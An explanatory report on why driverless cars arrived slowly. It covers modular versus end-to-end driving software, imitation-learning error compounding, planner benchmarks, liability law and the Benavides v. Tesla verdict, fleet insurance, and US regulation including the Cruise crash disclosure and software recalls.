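In the Tempe crash, Uber's software lost the record of Elaine Herzberg's path between the step that recognised her and the step that predicted where she would go. Most early driverless cars had a modular pipeline, with separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and information can be lost between any two of them. In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration. If the end-to-end design is better, driverless cars may have come late partly because companies chose the modular one.

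### One cyclist, two designs

Suppose a cyclist ahead is about to swerve round a parked van. She glances over her shoulder, and the van's door starts to open. A modular pipeline might handle the scene like this.

| Part | What it passes on | What it can lose | What an engineer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Van, stationary; cyclist, 60 feet ahead at 12 mph | The glance and the moving door | Were both objects in the right place? |
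| Prediction | 70% chance that she swerves, 30% that she stops | How unclear the camera's view of her was | Did she do what the software expected? |
| Planning | Slow to 10 mph and stay behind her | The options it rejected | Was the path safe, given the prediction? |
| Control | Brake and steering commands | Little | Did the car follow the path? |

If the car passes too close, an engineer can read these outputs, find the part that failed and repair it. But each part receives only the information engineers thought to include. They could add entries for glances and doors, but the list would never be complete. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gives the example of chickens that want to cross a road and geese that are just standing in it. Programmers would struggle to define that difference in advance.

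An end-to-end network turns raw video into long lists of numbers that have no fixed meaning for a human reader. A cyclist's glance can affect the steering if similar glances came before swerves in the training data. During training, errors in the final steering command lead to small adjustments throughout the network, so the whole system improves at driving rather than at labelling objects. But if the car passes the cyclist too closely, an engineer can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop or treated the narrow gap as safe.

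Developers can also train the network to produce readable outputs, such as the objects it detects around the car or an explanation in words. These help, but *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Waymo, warns that they are not guaranteed to agree with the driving. For example, an engineer's screen may show a cyclist that had no effect on the steering.

The network can also learn the wrong lesson from so much data. In a post translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's system has to reduce about 2 billion pieces of input to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. If branches happened to be moving in many clips where drivers braked, a network could learn to brake for moving branches.

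### Why small errors compound

End-to-end systems usually begin with imitation learning, where engineers train a network to do what a good driver did in the same situation. Learned steering is older than the driverless-car industry. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a van using a tiny camera image and a laser range finder. After training on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, it drove 400 metres through a wooded part of Carnegie Mellon's campus at half a metre a second. Training took half an hour, while Pomerleau's colleagues had spent months building conventional software that was about as accurate.

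Pomerleau also identified the main weakness of learning from recorded human driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them rarely show how to recover from a mistake. After a small steering error, the view differs slightly from the training data, which makes another error more likely, and the car drifts further from the situations it has learned to handle.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly these mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a network makes the wrong decision a fraction ε of the time in situations that the expert also met. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make about Tε of them in T decisions. But one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which every later decision is wrong too, so the total can grow with the square of T, up to T²ε.

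For example, a network that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong would average 0.06 mistakes over a minute's 600 decisions if mistakes didn't compound. If it never recovered from its first mistake, so that every later decision was also wrong, it would average about 18 (εT²/2). Those mistakes would all fall in about 6% of minutes, with about 300 in each. The other 94% would contain none, so a short demonstration would probably look perfect.

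Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the learner drive, record the situations it got into, have the expert label each with the right action, and retrain on everything collected so far. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. They tested this on video games, including a racing game, where crashes hurt no one, but a bad driver can't be allowed to collect its own mistakes on a public road.

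Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), engineers at the chip company NVIDIA, instead created artificial examples of mistakes in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They used side cameras and altered images to show what a badly placed car would see, and paired each image with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. With about 72 hours of driving data, their network steered for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns. That is one human takeover every five minutes if each takeover lasted six seconds, as they assumed in their simulations.

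*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, reports that 30 million driving examples were too few for plain imitation, even when a separate perception system had already identified the objects. The researchers therefore added artificial disturbances to the examples and penalised the network for collisions and for leaving the road.

### What simulation and reinforcement learning add

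In reinforcement learning, a network drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results. It can learn from its own near-crashes without a recording of a human in the same situation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined this with imitation, using over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. In the hardest scenarios, the combination collided or left the road 38% less often than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, because the researchers had rewarded the network only for keeping clear of other vehicles and staying on the road.

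The other road users in that simulator replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. Newer simulators can generate their own scenes. Waymo (2026) introduced one that produces camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements) for events such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. Tesla's simulator generates what its cars' cameras would show after each driving command, so engineers can replay situations where a person had to intervene and see what newer software does. But a simulator that learned from ordinary traffic may be least realistic in the rare situations engineers most want to test.

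### What the companies run now

Tesla's driver assistance relied on hand-written code for much of its city driving until version 12, released in 2024. The release notes for that version, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe a single network that was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Elluswamy's main argument for the change is that driving involves many small value judgements, such as whether to cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which software can learn from people more easily than programmers can write them down.

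Human driving data also contains bad habits. InsideEVs described a demonstration of version 12 in which the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Elluswamy said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people stop completely. A company that wants its cars to drive lawfully therefore has to select its training examples, penalise violations or add a rule.

By June 2026, when Elluswamy gave the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's robotaxis were running without supervisors in Austin, Houston and Dallas. He described one network that takes in all the sensor data and produces the next action, along with readable outputs for debugging. He also showed a video of a driverless Tesla swerving round cyclists who had fallen into its path, a scene close to the example above. The video shows that an end-to-end system can handle such a scene,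 but not how often it does.

Waymo has moved in the same direction but has not adopted a pure end-to-end system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the industry's early collection of specialised models "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain, and favours fewer, larger models. In the current design, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts exchange the same kind of unlabelled numbers that an end-to-end network uses internally, and engineers can train them together. But the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If the main model proposed squeezing past the cyclist, this layer should reject the path.

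Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that they couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He gives no failure rates, and Waymo benefits if regulators and the public accept that standard, so his claim is weak evidence against its rivals. Still, few other companies have had as much opportunity to test both designs.

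EMMA, a design Waymo has published (Hwang et al.), adapts Gemini, Google's general AI model, to write out a driving path as text. It did well on standard tests, but it used only cameras and could consider at most four frames at a time. Even a faster version produced only three results a second, and a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 32 feet between results.

The long argument over sensors is relevant to this choice. Waymo's lidar measures distances directly, so a safety check can compare them with the main model's interpretation of the camera images. Tesla relies on cameras. Each car has two computers running copies of the network that check each other, but the copies are likely to misinterpret a scene in the same way. But lidar is hard to add to general AI models because they learn mostly from text and images. Hwang and colleagues list this among EMMA's limitations.

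### Do learned planners drive better?

Tests of planning software have often favoured simple rules. In an open-loop test, software predicts what a human driver did next, but its predictions don't move the car. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move a simulated car and affect the situations it faces next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) used nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of real driving data with a simulator. Learned planners were good at predicting the human driver, but a rule-based method more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed-loop tests. We would expect this result from compounding errors.

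The test may have been unfair to learned planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also ranked a rule-based planner first in closed-loop testing, but acknowledged that the simulated traffic followed similar rules, which may have helped that planner. *nuPlan-R* (2025) changed how the traffic reacts, and the rule-based planners' scores fell while the learned planners' scores rose.

Look (2026) gathered more recent nuPlan scores in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. Every planner in this table received a detailed map and the true positions of objects, and drove among traffic that reacted to its driving.

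| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best textbook planner | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| CaRL | Learned, by reinforcement | 90.6 | No score |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, plus rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

The combination of learning and rules has the highest score in both columns. *Mosaic* (2026) reports the same pattern more widely, finding that learned planners improved substantially whenever researchers added rules. On ordinary scenarios, CaRL, which uses only learning, comes within 2.3 points of the combination.

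Real cars don't get perfect information, so Look also ran a harder test. He kept the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end research model, but replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook methods in turn. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, largely by avoiding stationary and oncoming cars. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, this textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner caused those crashes.

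This result shows that a planner learned from data can be worse than a textbook method, even when both receive the same information. It doesn't show that hand-written planning is better in general, since a newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenarios and UniAD is far from what Tesla or Waymo runs.

Learned planners improve predictably with more computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of human driving. As computing increased, failures in closed-loop simulation fell roughly according to a power law, so each tenfold increase cut the avoidable failures by a similar percentage. To use ten times as much computing efficiently, Waymo would need a model about four times as large and nearly three times as many examples.

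The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing. Their small size suits a car, which has to run its model on board, but it also means that driving models need a lot of data for their size. The researchers saw signs that prediction errors were approaching a minimum, perhaps because the data were limited or because the models received only a simplified description of each scene. A separate perception system supplied that description, so the results support learned planning but don't show that a pure end-to-end system is better.

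### Would the cars have come sooner?

One learned system probably would not have produced a driverless car sooner in the 2010s. NVIDIA's network needed frequent takeovers in 2016, and two years later Waymo's plain imitation learning was still failing when trained on 30 million examples. The British company Wayve committed to end-to-end learning in 2017, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. It had no public driverless service when Waymo opened one in 2020, though it was much younger and smaller than Waymo. Wayve now sells its system to carmakers such as Nissan.

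Tesla's history is better evidence that older methods caused some delay. Musk's promises failed for eight years before version 12, and Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis about two years after that version. But Tesla's computers, training data and simulators also improved during that time, so we can't attribute all of the progress to the new design.

The services on the road don't settle the matter either. Waymo's crash record shows that its approach can be safe, but Tesla has no comparable record. The companies also differ in their sensors, maps and experience, so even a clear gap in safety wouldn't show which software design was responsible.

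### Do software agents start further ahead?

In his interview with Karpathy, Patel objected that self-driving took so long largely because engineers had to build reliable perception and common sense from scratch. Today's general AI models already have much of this. They can make sense of a person waving traffic down the road without special training. Patel suggested that putting AI to work in a new field might therefore be like taking a modern self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

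Other writers on AI go further, arguing that car companies kept their special-purpose modules partly out of habit and partly because they were afraid to rely on a single trained system for safety. On this view, we can learn little from the cars' slow progress about systems that began as one large model trained on enormous amounts of data.

Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much language models can do without extra work. He said they still make many mistakes and have gaps that people need to fill, and that he doesn't expect "magical generalization completely out of the box". He also pointed out that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, so software agents have to handle far more kinds of situations than self-driving cars do.

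Waymo's experience in 2026 gives Karpathy some support. Its cars use a Gemini-trained component to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, it can prompt the car to turn round even though the lane is clear. But Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car and judge space poorly, so they only give hints to the faster software. Four months after Waymo described this design, its cars began driving past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Nobody outside the company knows what the component contributed in those cases, but general knowledge somewhere in the system wasn't enough to prevent them.

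Speed is less of a problem for most software agents. An agent can usually take a minute to decide which file to edit, so a large general model can do the whole job instead of advising a smaller model. Patel made this point too, and Karpathy largely agreed, although he expected computing costs to impose some limits.

Agents improved faster in 2026 than most forecasters expected, which fits Patel's argument better. General models have clearly given agents a faster start than the cars had. But the 80% success rate AI reached on three-hour tasks in April is still short of Karpathy's first nine, and a fast start doesn't show that the later nines will be any easier to reach.

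## Who pays when a driverless car crashes?

When a human driver hits someone, the driver's insurer usually pays, and the carmaker pays only if something was wrong with the car. When nobody is driving, the injured person has to claim against whoever built the driving software, whoever runs the car, or both, and Waymo does both for its robotaxis.

### Why a software defect is hard to prove

Negligence means harming someone by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Product liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. Under strict product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

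Negligence is fairly easy to prove against a driver who ran a red light, because traffic law sets the standard and a camera or witness can show the driver broke it. A design defect is harder to prove. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes two tests used in Florida. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. The claimant needs expert testimony and must show that the defect was probably a substantial cause of the injury. If software ran the red light, an expert may have to explain how it interpreted the signal, what other design was possible at the time, and why that design would have stopped the car.

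The company also holds most of the evidence. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case behind that court order, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data didn't exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. The judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A family may find lawyers and experts to take on such a case after a death, but is unlikely to find them after a minor crash.

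Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed judging the software as if it were a driver. If the car ran a light where a careful human would have stopped, the company would be negligent, whatever went wrong in the code. The European Union has instead given its member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that count software as a product and have courts presume a defect in some cases where one is too complex to prove.

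### One crash under four sets of rules

Suppose a car's software misreads a red light, and the car hits a cyclist, who loses $200,000 in medical bills and wages.

| Car | Who pays the cyclist | What she has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised Tesla in the United States | The owner's insurer, and perhaps Tesla | That the owner failed to watch the road; to make Tesla pay, usually a defect too |
| Waymo robotaxi in the United States | Waymo and its insurers | That Waymo was negligent or its software defective |
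| Self-driving car in Britain | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the company at fault | That the car was driving itself and caused the crash |
| Self-driving car in Germany | The insurer of the car's keeper | That the car injured her while in use |

With the Tesla, the cyclist has an easy claim against the owner, who should have braked. But the owner's insurance may cover only the legal minimum, which in California is $30,000 for one person's injuries, so the cyclist also has a reason to sue Tesla. If a jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and each party paid only its own share, Tesla would owe about $66,000.

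With the robotaxi, no driver shares the blame, so Waymo could owe the full $200,000. It can pay, since California requires companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages. The cyclist still has to prove her case in theory, but the car's own cameras would probably have recorded the red light, and Waymo would have little reason to argue about its software in open court.

Britain treats compensation separately from punishment. Under a 2018 act, as described by the law firm Shoosmiths, insurers compensate the victims of crashes caused by automated cars. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove that the car was defective. The insurer takes on the harder job of recovering the money from the manufacturer.

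The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with responsibility for the driving. Each approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control but isn't driving and, with some exceptions, commits no offence if the car runs a red light. A car with no such person aboard also needs a licensed operator, whose duties include maintenance and insurance, according to Browne Jacobson.

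Britain's safety standard for self-driving cars is higher than the human average. *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, from 39 Essex Chambers, quotes the act's requirement that the cars be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Companies that break the rules can be fined or lose their approval, and Ashfords notes that giving false safety information can lead to criminal charges if someone dies or is seriously injured. The rules protecting users weren't in force when the act passed, and in 2025 the government planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

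Germany's rule is fundamentally different because the keeper of any car, automated or not, is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless. Replacing the driver with software therefore changes little for an injured cyclist. But Germany doubled the limit on this liability for automated driving, to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour on a road where Autopilot would have kept it to 45. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

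According to the court order, the Tesla detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but neither sounded a warning nor braked. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had also locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. The company recorded all this and did little to restrict him.

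The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers better and kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, its steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. Tesla replied that McGee knew he was responsible and had admitted that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash. The judge threw out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, as Fortune (2025) reported, but let the jury consider the design.

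On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. The company had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

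The judge refused to overturn the verdict on 19 February 2026, and Tesla appealed on 16 March, as Tesla (2026) told investors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, insurers and other business groups argue in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In response to part of this argument, the plaintiffs say that Cadillac's rival system already would not work outside its approved roads.

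Causation looks like the weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts accepted that a geofence wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. The plaintiffs therefore have to argue that Autopilot had made him complacent. That fits the research on supervision, and McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. But nobody can show what he would have done in an ordinary car.

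The punitive award could also be reversed or reduced. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify one. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That cut would bring the total down to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

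Juries don't always blame Tesla. According to Marquette Law School, the company won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was outside the car. Most suits end before a jury hears them. In September 2026 Tesla settled on secret terms with the family of a driver who died when his car hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles an hour. Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading".

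### When no driver shares the blame

The law firm Hanson Bridgett points out that a driverless truck has no human to take two-thirds of the fault. If the damages were the same as in *Benavides*, the company would owe the full $129 million in compensation, three times Tesla's share, plus any punitive damages.

No well-known court case has yet shown how a jury would judge a robotaxi's driving, because companies have settled the most prominent claims. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. General Motors settled in 2018 with a motorcyclist who said one of its test cars had swerved into him in San Francisco. The Uber and General Motors cars both had safety drivers. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian whom one of its robotaxis had dragged. These settlements compensate victims but give later claimants little guidance on what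 they would have to prove.

Mercedes-Benz went further than most carmakers by saying it would accept responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, caused while in control. The promise covered little driving because, in the United States, the system worked only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in early 2026, reportedly because demand was low and the system was expensive to build.

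### How do insurers price a fleet?

One driver has too few crashes for an insurer to learn much from them, so the insurer sets the price using the records of similar people. For a large fleet, the insurer can also learn from the fleet's own record. The price of insurance per mile is roughly the number of claims per mile times the average cost of a claim, plus an allowance for expenses, profit and rare disasters.

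Waymo had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about 0.67 per million miles. If each crash cost Waymo a hypothetical $100,000, the total would be about 7 cents a mile, or $21 million a year at its November mileage. That assumes Waymo pays for every crash, although other drivers cause many of them. One verdict the size of *Benavides* would add 78 cents a mile for that year. Fleet operators therefore often pay small claims themselves and buy insurance mainly against very large ones.

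Shared software makes the risk of disaster harder to price. Suppose 4,500 human drivers each have a 1% chance of a costly crash in a year. If their crashes are independent, the insurer can expect about 45 a year, and will nearly always see between 30 and 60. Now suppose 4,500 robotaxis share one program, which each year has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every car crash. The average is still 45 crashes a year, but on average 99 years in every 100 have none and one has 4,500. Real fleets are nowhere near this extreme, and a company can ground its cars after the first few crashes, but an insurer still needs more money in reserve for the robotaxis than for the human drivers.

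A company that pays for all losses from its cars' crashes has a reason to deploy them slowly, even if they are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 crashes costing $100,000 each. They and their insurers would pay the $100 million, and carmakers would pay almost none of it. If driverless cars prevented 80% of those crashes, the total would fall to $20 million, but the company would pay all of it and receive nothing from the people who avoided a crash.

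The company can recover the cost through its prices, since its passengers no longer need to insure themselves as drivers. This is easier for a robotaxi operator, which collects a fare on every trip and maintains its own cars. A carmaker gets paid once and then may face claims for 15 years over a car that someone else maintains. Liability is probably one reason driverless cars arrived as taxis rather than cars for sale.

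### Did liability delay driverless cars?

The business groups in *Benavides* call large verdicts an "innovation tax" and predict that companies will abandon new safety features. These groups have an interest in lower damages, and their prediction isn't evidence that any company has held back a driverless car.

Audi is the best example of delay. In 2017 it announced a Level 3 traffic-jam system for its A8 saloon, but dropped it in 2020 without switching it on for customers. Audi mainly blamed the lack of international rules for approving such systems, though news reports also mentioned worries about liability. Carmakers have also sought protection from lawsuits. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, and Electrek reports that a lobbying firm had recently begun working for Tesla on the subject.

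In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, and Google and Mercedes made similar commitments. Volvo still hasn't sold a driverless car, so accepting liability wasn't enough to bring one to market.

*Benavides* doesn't seem to have slowed Tesla either. Less than six months after the verdict, the company began removing the safety monitors from its Austin robotaxis, leaving no employee in those cars to prevent a crash or share the blame. It also told investors that it had set aside only an "immaterial" amount for the case. The $200 million in punitive damages was about 0.02% of Tesla's market value, so a smaller company might have reacted differently.

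Comparing countries gives stronger evidence. In 2018 Britain settled who would compensate victims, and in 2021 Germany passed a law allowing Level 4 cars in approved areas. American liability law changed little and left much to the courts, yet the United States has far more robotaxis than either country. If unclear liability had been the main obstacle, Britain and Germany should have been ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the leading American companies started in the United States and European approval rules differ in other ways.

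Companies rarely publish a decision not to launch something, and their lawyers' advice is confidential, so liability may have delayed some launches without outsiders knowing. It may also have led Waymo to raise its own safety standard for removing its drivers. Its clearest effect, though, is on which products companies sell. As long as a human must watch the road, that person usually gets most of the blame for a crash, so carmakers have a reason to keep selling driver assistance even as the software improves. The *Benavides* verdict weakens that incentive if it survives the appeal, because the jury made Tesla pay even though it also blamed the driver.

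## What have regulators been able to stop?

In the United States the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A driverless car is both vehicle and driver, so no single agency decides whether it may run. Regulators have stopped individual companies within weeks of a serious crash, but they have been less able to ensure that a fault stays fixed.

### Who decides what?

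NHTSA sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but it doesn't approve cars in advance. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the standards, and none of the standards yet covers how well software drives. Waymo could therefore put its system into ordinary Jaguars, which have steering wheels and pedals, without federal permission.

A vehicle without manual controls may break standards that assume a human driver, in which case its maker needs an exemption. The usual exemption has covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year per company. General Motors applied for one in February 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, and shelved the vehicle in July 2024 while still waiting for an answer. In August 2025 Zoox received an exemption that let it demonstrate its vehicles but not charge for rides.

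Companies must also report crashes. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. The agency opened an investigation.

States control who may drive on their roads. Arizona lets a company run driverless cars once it has certified that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if their driving system fails. Texas required no permit from 2017 until May 2026, when it began requiring a state authorisation based largely on companies' own statements. Even permissive states can intervene, as Arizona's governor did when he suspended Uber's testing eight days after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg.

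California is stricter, requiring separate approvals from the DMV for road safety and the CPUC for paid rides. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules from April 2026 that require a company to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to open a service. A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day could cover either distance in five days. Even 50,000 miles without a serious failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. The harder requirement is probably the safety case, in which the company must argue, with evidence, that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

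Cities in California cannot veto self-driving car services. San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's latest expansion, arguing that stopped cars could block trolley tracks, that taxis would lose business and that local governments should have a say. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission rejected the protest because it raised issues that the commission had already decided or that were the DMV's responsibility.

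### The Cruise crash

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over. It hadn't detected her underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but here it injured her further.

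A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including some of those who briefed officials. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but they didn't mention the dragging aloud, even when the internet connection failed. The company was preoccupied with correcting news reports that its car had hit the woman first.

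| Audience | What Cruise disclosed at first |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the robotaxi hit her |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging didn't play; a full copy later that day; a written report that left it out |
| The DMV | A video that may not have played fully, with no spoken mention of the dragging |
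| The CPUC | An offer to show the video, which employees say the commission declined |

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging only from another agency. The order applied only to California, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

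### Was it the regulators or Cruise's own conduct?

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had deliberately misled regulators (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

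In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, noted in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had not corrected the omission in a follow-up report ten days after the crash. The office fined the company $500,000 and agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise complied with the agreement. The admission seems stronger evidence than a review Cruise had paid for, although a company may admit more than it believes to avoid a trial.

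Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, paid the CPUC $112,500. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the fines alone can't explain its decision. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

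The DMV caused the first stoppage, but Cruise's own conduct probably made it much longer and more expensive. Cruise issued a software update to correct the pull-over fault in 950 cars in November 2023, but the company could not restore regulators' trust so quickly. Fortune (2024) quotes the law firm's criticism of an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators" among Cruise's managers. California was still willing to allow driverless cars, and the DMV approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles eleven weeks after suspending Cruise. No regulator had ordered Cruise off the roads in Arizona or Texas, so General Motors could have rebuilt the service there if it had been willing to pay.

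### How does a recall work when the repair is software?

An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. Owners of ordinary cars usually get a letter and visit a dealer, but Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can install new software without involving anyone else. Two NHTSA documents, including the agency's acknowledgement, give the dates for the 2026 freeway construction-zone recall.

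| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee restricts freeway driving |
| 1 June | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the problem and requests more data |
| 8 June | The board decides on a recall |
| 12 June | Waymo notifies NHTSA |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
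| 29 June | Every driverless car has the new software |

Waymo's whole fleet had the new software six weeks after the Bay Area incidents. That is very fast for a recall, since some owners of ordinary cars never bring them in. But Waymo had reduced the immediate danger on the second day by restricting where its cars drove.

Sometimes a company finishes the repair before it files the recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers the cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had updated them all by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. Rivers reported that Waymo had also completed the fix before one of its two November 2026 recalls, which covered cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them to. A recall of this kind mainly creates a public record that NHTSA can check the company against.

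An update can also cause a defect. The school-bus recall covered versions from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that one update introduced the fault and a later one had to correct it.

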